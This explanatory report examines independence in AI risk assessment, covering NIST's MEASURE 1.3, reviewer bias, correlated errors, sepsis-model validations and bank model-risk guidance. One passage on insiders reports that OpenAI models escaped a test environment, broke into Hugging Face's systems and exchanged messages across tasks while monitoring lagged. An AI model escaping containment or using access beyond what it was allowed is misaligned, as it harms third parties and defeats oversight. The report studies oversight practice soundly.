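# Independence in AI risk assessment: when internal non-developer experts and external assessors should review AI systems

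## What does independent assessment of an AI system mean?

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The people who built a system usually know it best, and they do much of this work. In an independent assessment, someone else does the work or checks it, such as an employee from another part of the company, a hired firm, a university laboratory or a government institute. Two assessments called "independent" may therefore have little in common.

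The US government's two-sentence version of the idea appears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST released the guide on 26 January 2023 after 18 months of drafting. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The guide is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policy and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, and MEASURE 1.3 deals with independence.

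### MEASURE 1.3, clause by clause

In the provision, NIST calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who "did not serve as front-line developers for the system", or both. It also calls for organisations to consult domain experts, users, affected communities, and "AI actors" from outside the team that developed or deployed the system, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An AI actor is anyone with an active part in a system's life, from design to daily operation.

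The framework does not define "front-line developer." Its closest guidance is an appendix of task descriptions, which lists creating, selecting, calibrating, training and testing models under AI development, and planning and data collection under AI design. It makes sense to count people who do either kind of work, since whoever chose the training data has as much reason to defend the result as whoever ran the training. A front-line developer is then anyone who designs, trains, builds or tunes the system under assessment. This definition is awkward in two cases. An engineer who only tests models inside the development team is arguably a front-line developer, because the appendix lists testing as a development task. The definition would also let a product manager responsible for the launch date assess the launch, since that manager is arguably not a front-line developer.

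The words "for the system" limit the exclusion to one system, so an engineer who built last year's model, or who works on a related one, qualifies as an internal expert this year. In a small company, nobody else may have the skill to review the system. But two engineers could then review each other's systems, and each would have a motive to be lenient. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST describes a wider separation as best practice, in which the people who build and use models are separate from those who verify and validate them. The appendix adds that, ideally, those who verify and validate are also different people from those who test and evaluate.

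"And/or" allows the assessors to be all insiders, all outsiders, or a mixture, so a company can meet the provision for years without using anyone from outside. "Involved" is an even weaker requirement, because the non-developers need not lead the assessment, choose the tests, sign the conclusions or have the power to stop a release. A development team could run the whole assessment with one colleague from another department present, and the company could still fairly claim to have met the provision, though NIST presumably hoped for more.

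NIST does not specify an interval for "regular". It writes elsewhere that organisations should test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, because a measurement early in a system's life can differ from a later one and some risks stay latent until the system or its surroundings change. One review before launch is clearly too little. Whether a yearly review is enough depends on how fast the system changes. The words "and updates", which follow, are harder to interpret. The preceding outcome, MEASURE 1.2, concerns the regular assessment and updating of metrics and controls, and both outcomes belong to a category about choosing methods. So NIST probably wants the non-developers to ask whether the company is measuring the right things, as well as to review the results.

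The second sentence gives people a smaller role. Assessors judge the system, whereas people who are consulted offer knowledge or opinions to those who judge it. Risk tolerance qualifies only the consultation, so an organisation that follows the text can cite a high tolerance as a reason not to consult its users, but not as a reason to leave non-developers out of its assessments.

Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST does not set this tolerance. It expects organisations to follow any law, regulation or sector guidance that applies to them and, where none exists, to define and document a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST does say that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. Short of that limit, the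 organisation whose system is being assessed decides how much consultation is necessary, so how to choose reviewers according to risk is a separate question.

### How the wording changed

NIST's development timeline (2021) lists a concept paper in December 2021, followed by two drafts for comment. The placement and description of independent assessment changed between them.

| Version | Place | Role of the assessors | People to consult | Qualifier |
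| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, March 2022 | Map, category 4 | An independent third party, or experts who were not front-line developers, should conduct the evaluation | Experts, stakeholders, impacted communities | "Ideally" |
| Second draft, August 2022 | MEASURE 1.3 | Non-developer internal experts, independent assessors or both take part in regular assessments | Domain experts, users, external stakeholders, affected communities | None |
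| Version 1.0, January 2023 | MEASURE 1.3 | As in August | Domain experts, users, AI actors outside the team, affected communities | Consultation depends on risk tolerance |

The March wording survives in a copy of the draft that the consulting firm Avanade annotated and returned to NIST. In that draft, independent evaluation applied to one decision, which was whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether anyone can manage those risks. The move to Measure turned an ideal into a listed outcome and a single evaluation into a recurring one. But from August on, the independent party only had to be involved in the evaluation, rather than conduct it as in the March draft. The later wording also dropped the words "third party" and the direct link to the question of benefit against risk.

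BSA, a trade association of software companies, noted that NIST's first draft recognised independent review only under Map, and argued that it matters throughout a system's development. BSA asked NIST to add independence to Govern, next to the provisions on accountability, which would have made it part of how a company is organised as well as how it runs tests. NIST did not adopt the suggestion in its second draft in August. The accountability outcomes under Govern in that draft cover roles, training and the responsibility of executives.

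NIST loosened the text in two other ways between August and January. The August draft said that independent review "improves the effectiveness of testing", while version 1.0 says that processes for independent review "can improve" it. NIST also added the risk-tolerance condition. Amazon Web Services had asked NIST to add that the costs of measuring properties such as robustness and explainability may not be warranted in low-risk uses. But the company was commenting on the framework's general discussion of risk tolerance and did not mention MEASURE 1.3, so its letter is weak evidence about why NIST added the condition there.

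### What NIST suggests in the Playbook

NIST's Playbook, a companion to the framework, suggests actions for each outcome. Its entry for MEASURE 1.3, in the *Measure* chapter, opens by arguing that AI systems are brittle, that their failure modes are poorly described, and that they transfer poorly from the setting where they were trained and tested. Classical measures average over many test cases, so they can hide small pockets of serious failure. People who did not build the system help to give a fuller picture of how it performs. This argument concerns coverage, so it would hold even if every developer were candid. NIST addresses motive in the framework itself, writing that independent review can mitigate "internal biases and potential conflicts of interest".

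Three of the eight suggested actions that follow concern the assessors' independence. An organisation should examine whether its testing process gives people an incentive to find risks. It should use separate testing teams, so that they can make independent decisions and correct the course of a project. It should also check the "independence and stature" of those who test and oversee systems, including whether they have the resources to do the job. Most of the other actions concern whom to consult. They include trying out prototypes with end users early and continuously, evaluating whether feedback from outside groups feeds into decisions, and involving people in assessing changes in deployment, such as retiring an algorithm. NIST also proposes questions for the organisation to answer in writing, including how far people affected by the system's outputs can test it themselves.

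In this entry, NIST says testers should have the "required levels" of independence but does not specify those levels. It lists two older documents as references but explains neither: the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on model risk, and IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that defines independent verification. A company that wants to know how much separation is enough has to consult those documents or decide for itself.

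NIST had not published a revision of either text by autumn 2026. A notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework describes a revised version as in progress, and the Playbook is to be revised after that. The notice also mentions the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MEASURE 1.3 contains none of these, but its Playbook entry is more likely to be affected because one of its eight actions is to evaluate a "demographically diverse internal team". NIST has added material around the unchanged core, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Both appear on the agency's main page for the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The agency has renamed its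 general topic page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), but as of 30 September 2026 the framework was still there under its old name.

### Parties to an assessment, and five kinds of independence

Auditors traditionally classify assessments by who conducts them. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a stake in the relationship, typically as a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is neither the supplier nor the customer. Some writers on AI instead use "second party" for a contractor hired by the developer and "third party" only for assessors with no contract at all, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who paid for an assessment.

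The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, uses only two of these categories. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes self-administered assessments from independent external ones, which include audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). NTIA treats the two as complements. A company's own assessment finds problems early and builds skill within the company, and outsiders can then verify it. For the riskiest systems, NTIA says outside evaluation "may be necessary". MEASURE 1.3 is less strict, because a first-party assessment by qualifying employees satisfies it at any level of risk.

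NTIA also distinguishes between two jobs an outsider can do: checking whether the company's claims about its system are true, and measuring the system against an external benchmark. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, an audit should examine whether the system is fit for its purpose, whether it performs as claimed, and whether it has reduced risk sufficiently in the evaluators' own view. An honest auditor who only checks claims can still miss a danger that the company made no claims about.

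So whether the assessor is an insider or an outsider is only part of the matter. "Independent" can mean at least five things:

- The assessor did not build the system, and so has no design choices of their own to defend and does not share the builders' assumptions about where it might fail.
- The assessor does not report to those who built it. A manager who wants to ship the product then has no say over the assessor's promotion.
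- Payment does not depend on the finding. This rules out a bonus tied to the launch as well as a fee that is due only if the system passes.
- The assessor chooses the methods: which tests to run, on which version, and when to stop.
- The assessor is free to publish, including conclusions that the company dislikes.

MEASURE 1.3 requires only that internal experts did not serve as front-line developers of the system. NIST does not define "independent" in "independent assessors". The Playbook entry touches on reporting lines and incentives, and its mention of "independent decisions" might cover the choice of methods, but it does not address an assessor's right to publish.

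Suppose a lender builds a model to score loan applications and hires an outside laboratory to check it. The laboratory had no part in building the model, reports to the lender's risk committee rather than the development team, and collects the same fee whatever it finds. But its contract limits it to a list of tests and allows the lender to withhold the report. The lender also employs a statistician in its audit department who may run any test she likes on the model, though she cannot publish her findings either, and she and the developers ultimately work for the same chief executive. Either arrangement would satisfy MEASURE 1.3, but if the model fails only on applicants with irregular incomes and no test on the laboratory's list covers them, only the statistician could find the fault.

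## Why should developers not be the only judges of their own system?

There are four reasons the lender should not rely on its developers alone to test and approve the loan model, even though they know it better than the laboratory or the statistician does. The developers may have something to gain from a good result. Their role may bias them even if they gain nothing and try hard to be fair. They built the model on shared assumptions, so they are likely to overlook the same faults. And even if they are right about everything, a regulator or a rejected applicant has no way to tell.

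Commercial pressure, shared blind spots and the lack of outside verification need different remedies. Paying developers a bonus for every fault they find would relieve the commercial pressure but would not help with faults that none of them can see. A colleague from another department might see those faults, but the regulator would still have to rely on the company's word.

### Commercial and career pressure

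A company earns nothing from a system until it is released, so a serious finding that delays the launch in the final month costs the company money. Engineers have a similar but smaller incentive to avoid delay if their promotion depends on the launch. This pressure can bias an assessment even if nobody falsifies a result. Someone must decide which tests to run, what score counts as a pass and whether to spend another week on a strange result, and a developer in a hurry can make each decision in favour of release and defend it afterwards. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a write-up by Stanford's AI institute (HAI) of an October 2024 workshop, quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence complaining that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

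Medicine has the best-measured parallel, because manufacturers pay for many trials of their own products and other funders pay for the rest. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pools 75 papers to compare the two groups. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

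A reader using the standard checklist for badly run trials would have missed this tilt and trusted the sponsored studies slightly more. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting of outcomes, except that sponsored studies did better on blinding. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers).

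One innocent explanation for part of this is that companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. That alone would produce more favourable results, but it would not explain why the conclusions drifted away from the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern more recently, with results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are not typical, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in AI testing. But an AI developer usually has more freedom than a drug company over what to test and how, so it would be surprising if the effect were absent.

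### Bias that people do not notice in themselves

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, honest staff and stiff penalties may not be enough, because pressure doesn't work only through deliberate choices. In three experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can step out of a partisan role when they have good reason to.

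The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor (p = 0.037). Age and years of experience made no difference.

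Eight percentage points is a modest gap, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount. But the manipulation was very weak. It was only a line in the instructions, with no real client, no fee and nobody to answer to. The auditors were also on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

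The second experiment measured what people believe separately from what they say for a client. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure. On average, sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

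The pay scheme had no significant effect on these private estimates. The role biased agents whether they received a flat fee, a share of the client's gain or the hope of future business. Agents also underestimated the bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

In the third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the gap persisted, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Over half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and a quarter of them were. The experimenters also asked the buyers and sellers for private estimates and paid them for accuracy. Sellers estimated $18.4 million and buyers $11.0 million. Of the participants in these experiments, sellers are the most like developers, who also have something to sell and know the arguments for it well.

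Moore and colleagues suggest that people more easily recall arguments they have already made for one side, and that they adjust their beliefs to fit positions they have taken in public. Both mechanisms apply to an engineer who has spent a year defending a design in meetings. The participants in the last two experiments were mostly in their twenties, and half an hour with an invented company is very different from a career. Still, the result suggests limits to what a company can fix by changing pay. Removing the launch bonus leaves the engineer in the same role, and threatening to punish dishonesty does little to people who believe what they are saying.

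The biased professionals in the first experiment were external auditors, so outsiders can be biased too. Their bias depended on whom they thought they were working for.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

Two fair-minded people with nothing to gain can still miss the same thing. How much this matters is a question of simple probability. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a given fault with probability p. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 when one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's, 1 when they miss exactly the same faults), the probability is

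p² + ρp(1 − p).

The added term is the covariance of the two misses. For p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the chance that both reviewers miss the fault is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, three times what it would be if they were independent.

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Chance that both miss a fault | Chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
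| 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

A reviewer who misses one fault in five lets 20 in 100 through. A second reviewer of equal skill reduces that to 4 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but only to 12 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In general, the second reviewer catches an extra (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) of all faults, where p is the share each reviewer misses alone and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of extra faults caught. The last column matters most when choosing the second reviewer, because it shows what share of the first reviewer's missed faults the second will also miss. At a correlation of 0.5, someone who normally misses one fault in five will miss three in five of these.

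The second-best expert in the company may therefore be the wrong person to add. An independent reviewer who misses 60% of all faults does as well as the skilled colleague, since 0.2 × 0.6 is also 0.12, and an independent reviewer who misses fewer is the better choice. A reviewer who is strong where the first is weak is best, because the correlation between their misses can then fall below zero. For the lender, that might be someone who has worked with seasonal labourers and knows what their bank statements look like. The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that the company acts on any fault either reviewer finds.

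Even people who have never met can make highly correlated mistakes. In multi-version programming, several programs vote on each answer so that one program's mistake does no harm. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Over a million test cases, 23 of the 27 programs were each right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once.

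Knight and Leveson suspected from the start that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems, even when they work separately, and the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Others have since replicated the result with varying percentages, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The post also raises the possibility that the shared specification contributed. If so, a company's second team could repeat the first team's mistakes by working from the same requirements document.

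Using another company's AI model for the second review doesn't help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

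*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported a similar result for forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. Neither study measured missed faults, so these numbers do not belong in the formula above. Newer models have since outperformed those in both studies, but if more accurate models tend to agree more, the newer ones may well be more alike.

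Developers can miss a serious fault in their own system if the people it affects are scarce in their test data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. It found that 79.6% of the people in one of the field's standard test sets and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of each. If a group made up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 35% in that group would add less than two percentage points to the overall error rate.

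Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

NIST released one of the two skewed test sets in 2015 as part of an effort to make such data more geographically diverse. An outside assessor who relied on it would have had the same blind spot as the developers, even with no contractual ties to them. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so an insider helped audit one of the three products. The audit found the fault because it used new photographs, and an employee free to collect them could have found it too.

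Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

This suggests that the audit caused the improvement, but the evidence has gaps. The first round did not include Amazon or Kairos, so their rates of improvement are unknown, and five companies is a small sample. Buolamwini was an author of both papers, so the follow-up was partly a self-assessment. It does show that the audited companies could fix much of the problem in months. They had either not known about it or not cared enough to fix it, and because a public audit addresses both, the study cannot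 show which was the reason. The products tested are no longer current, and the percentages do not show how well face analysis works today.

### A verdict that outsiders cannot check

Suppose the developers are honest, unbiased and thorough, and they report that their system is safe. A careless company would publish the same report, and a reader who cannot see how either company tested has no reason to treat the two reports differently.

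An example with invented numbers shows how little a developer's own assessment may tell readers. Suppose eight systems in ten are safe, and developers on average pass every safe system and nine in ten unsafe ones. A pass then raises a reader's confidence that a system is safe from 80% to about 82%. If an assessor known to be stricter passes every safe system but only two in ten unsafe ones, a pass raises that confidence to about 95%. A careful developer may deserve the higher figure but gets the lower one, because readers can judge self-assessments only by the average. Honest companies therefore have the most to gain from an outside check.

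With the Epic Sepsis Model, US hospitals were reading a developer's assessment of its own system. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical software company whose products more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

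Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. They measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

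Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns partly to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores from patients whose doctors had acted before the alert. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong" and that the two sides differed over definitions, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had not faked its figure. Both figures were correct but measured different things, and a hospital that saw only the headline figure could not tell what Epic had measured.

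IBM, one of the face-analysis companies, repeated the audit on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%. The follow-up audit measured an error rate of 16.97%.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022 that addressed several criticisms of the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and measured AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had given the researchers a range of 0.83 to 0.86 in a Microsoft Teams meeting, so this time the developer's claim broadly held up.

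The outsiders still learned things that an average does not show. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. Hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude about 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and did not yet have the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

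Publishing more of the developers' own evaluations, the obvious alternative to outside review, may make those evaluations less rigorous. NTIA noted that companies often keep internal evaluations private and that pressure to disclose them may have this effect. Employees have a reason to look less hard for faults if they expect the public to read what they write. The self-assessments that outsiders would most like to read may therefore be candid only because they are private.

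### The case for leaving it to the developers

Developers could reply that these arguments compare them with an ideal reviewer who does not exist. Developers know where the training data was thin, which fixes failed, and which component has worried the team for months. An outsider with two weeks and a list of prompts will find only shallow faults. NTIA accepted much of this in 2024, when it wrote that internal evaluations benefit from access to the relevant material and were more mature and robust than independent ones. At the workshop Stanford HAI reported on, Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's internal team for attacking its own AI systems, said that understanding a product well helps in understanding its potential harms.

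The formula can also favour the developers. If the independent outsider misses 70% of faults, the pair misses 14%, which is worse than the 12% for two skilled colleagues with correlated errors. And developers are not always too sure of themselves. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate the reliability of their own programs, the median answer was 95%, and every program turned out to be right on more than 99% of tests. (Those students had no product to sell, of course.)

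Outsiders get things wrong too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals, but a buyer who had read only one of those studies could have formed almost any opinion of the model. The choice of method matters for outsiders as much as for developers. In the 2026 study, the second model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82 when the researchers scored each hospital visit once, and 0.72 when they scored every prediction made during the stay. Outsiders also have their own motives. An academic probably gets more attention for showing that a famous product fails than for showing that it works.

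Developers can also object that review takes time, and the second sepsis model is a strong example. It beat the first model at all four health systems and at every threshold, but the first large multicentre validation did not appear until February 2026, four years after the model's release. A rule that hospitals must wait for such a study would have kept them on the worse model for those four years. Companies may replace an AI system within months, so a slow review can end up describing a system that nobody uses any more.

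These are good reasons to put developers at the centre of an assessment, but weaker reasons to let them do it alone. Developers still face commercial pressure, and their expertise arguably makes the problem worse, because someone who knows where a system is weak also knows which tests to avoid. They are also still prone to unconscious bias. The auditors were biased despite their experience, and the agents were biased despite being paid for accuracy, though the effect may not be as large in an AI company as in a laboratory game.

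The argument that a second reviewer will catch the developers' blind spots holds only if the reviewer brings different data, methods or experience and is skilled enough to use them. An outsider who runs the developer's own test suite adds little, and one without enough access to examine the system properly may add less than a colleague would. Whether reviewers work for the company is therefore a poor guide to how much they will help find blind spots.

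Trust remains a problem even when the developers are right, because their greater knowledge does not help a reader who cannot verify it. Epic's second set of figures became more believable only after someone else had measured them. If a company builds a tool for its own use and nobody outside bears the risk, there may be no outsider to convince. But the lender has applicants and a regulator, who would see even the statistician's approval as the company vouching for itself.

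## Can reviewers inside the company be independent of the developers?

An internal non-developer expert is an employee who has the skill to judge a system but did not build it, such as a statistician at a lender who reviews its loan model. She can be fairly independent of the developers if she reports to someone outside their team, can hold up a release, earns the same whether or not the product launches, and keeps her job after making enemies, but she can't be independent of the company itself. She may not convince a regulator, but she could still stop a bad loan model before it rejects any applicants.

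### What insiders can see and what they can lose

The statistician can read the training data, the code and the notes on failed experiments without negotiating a contract. She can object to the definition of a "bad loan" while it is still in a planning document and can be changed in an afternoon. She can also review the model again next month, after the developers have retrained it. An outside assessor usually starts later and reviews only one version.

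Insiders are also likely to notice trouble first. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. According to a letter by members of Congress, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees had also warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) summarises the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

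An outside assessor on a short visit would probably have missed both signs. But early knowledge did little good, because one team did not see its importance and the two employees could not get anyone to act.

Working inside the company also puts pressure on a reviewer's judgement. Her employer decides whether to promote her, and she may want to join the developers' team later. She relies on the developers to explain the system, and they control how quickly they answer her questions. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people's private estimates shifted towards the side they represented, so these pressures may bias her judgement without her noticing.

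Owning shares also gives reviewers, even those on the safety team, a stake in the company's commercial success. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million in shares and a three-month delay would cut the company's value by 1%. An objection that causes this delay would cost her $20,000, whoever her manager is. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for, and other people bear the rest.

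### The three lines model

Large companies usually try to make internal reviewers independent by separating roles. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set out the standard version in its Three Lines Model (2020), which revised the older "three lines of defence". The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. Both belong to management and ultimately answer to the chief executive. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and is accountable to the board, usually through an audit committee.

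In an AI company, the team that trains a model is in the first line, and the team that evaluates its dangers would normally be in the second. Internal auditors would then check whether the evaluation team ran the tests the company committed to in its policy, and whether anyone acted on the results. They would not approve the model's release, because they would later have to audit their own decision. Management makes that decision, and the board can overrule it. The three lines model requires few documents, but internal auditors normally write a plan, a report of findings and a follow-up on whether management fixed the problems.

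The lender's statistician works in the audit department, so she is formally in the third line. But if she spends her year testing loan models, she is doing second-line work, and somebody else should audit it. If the lender counts her in both lines, it has one fewer check than its organisation chart shows.

### Effective challenge in US banks

A reviewer can be organizationally separate from the developers and still have no effect. US bank regulators addressed this problem in April 2011 with a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, which made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. The letter defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

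The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted the same guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) says that reviewers should have no stake in whether a model passes, and that banks can strengthen reviewers' incentives by tying their pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. Reviewers need technical skill and familiarity with the business that will use the model. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and a manager with enough influence to get the problems fixed.

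Each model has an owner in the business unit, who is accountable for its use and performance. Risk-control staff manage validation, the review of whether the model works as intended, and have authority to restrict the model's use. They report problems to senior management, which reports significant model risk to the board. Internal audit checks the whole arrangement and also reports to the board. Auditors who have validated models must not take part in that check.

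If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints until it fixes them. If they are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Control staff can grant temporary exceptions, with limits such as a deadline for finishing the validation. The bank keeps an inventory that lists each model, the people responsible for it, and the dates of completed and planned reviews. Its documentation must be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, and each validation report covers what the reviewers examined and the model's main limitations.

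Developers can do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and carries out further checks. Outside help is optional, and the FDIC tells banks to weigh its benefits against the cost and the time outsiders need to understand internal data and systems. The guidance also includes a good test of reviewers' influence, which is whether the bank can point to cases where a review changed a model or how the bank used it.

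The regulators replaced all this on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to bring about change. But its sections on validation and governance no longer mention reviewers' pay or control staff's authority to restrict a model. A bank with an urgent business need can now use a model before validation is complete, if it considers suitable controls. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

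The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its loan model but not a chatbot that explained the model's decisions to applicants. The third agency involved, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

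According to the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly right, and the 2011 guidance also judged independence by actions and outcomes. But biased reviewers usually believe they are being rigorous, and a board can check a reporting line much more easily than rigour. NIST's Playbook refers to the withdrawn 2011 guidance, which is arguably more useful than the new guidance for designing a review team.

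### An audit procedure for AI products

Bank validators mostly ask whether a model does what the bank wants. Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that also asks whether the company should want it. A dedicated team of employees checks a product during development against the company's declared ethical standards, such as its published AI principles. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages:

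1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the product requirements and the company's principles, review the intended use and consider whom the product could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who is involved in the product, interview them, and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They work through a checklist of the documents that should exist. These include model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a model and its training data.
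4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's standards, draw up a plan for fixing the problems with the developers, and write a summary report. A design history file holds the documents from all five stages.

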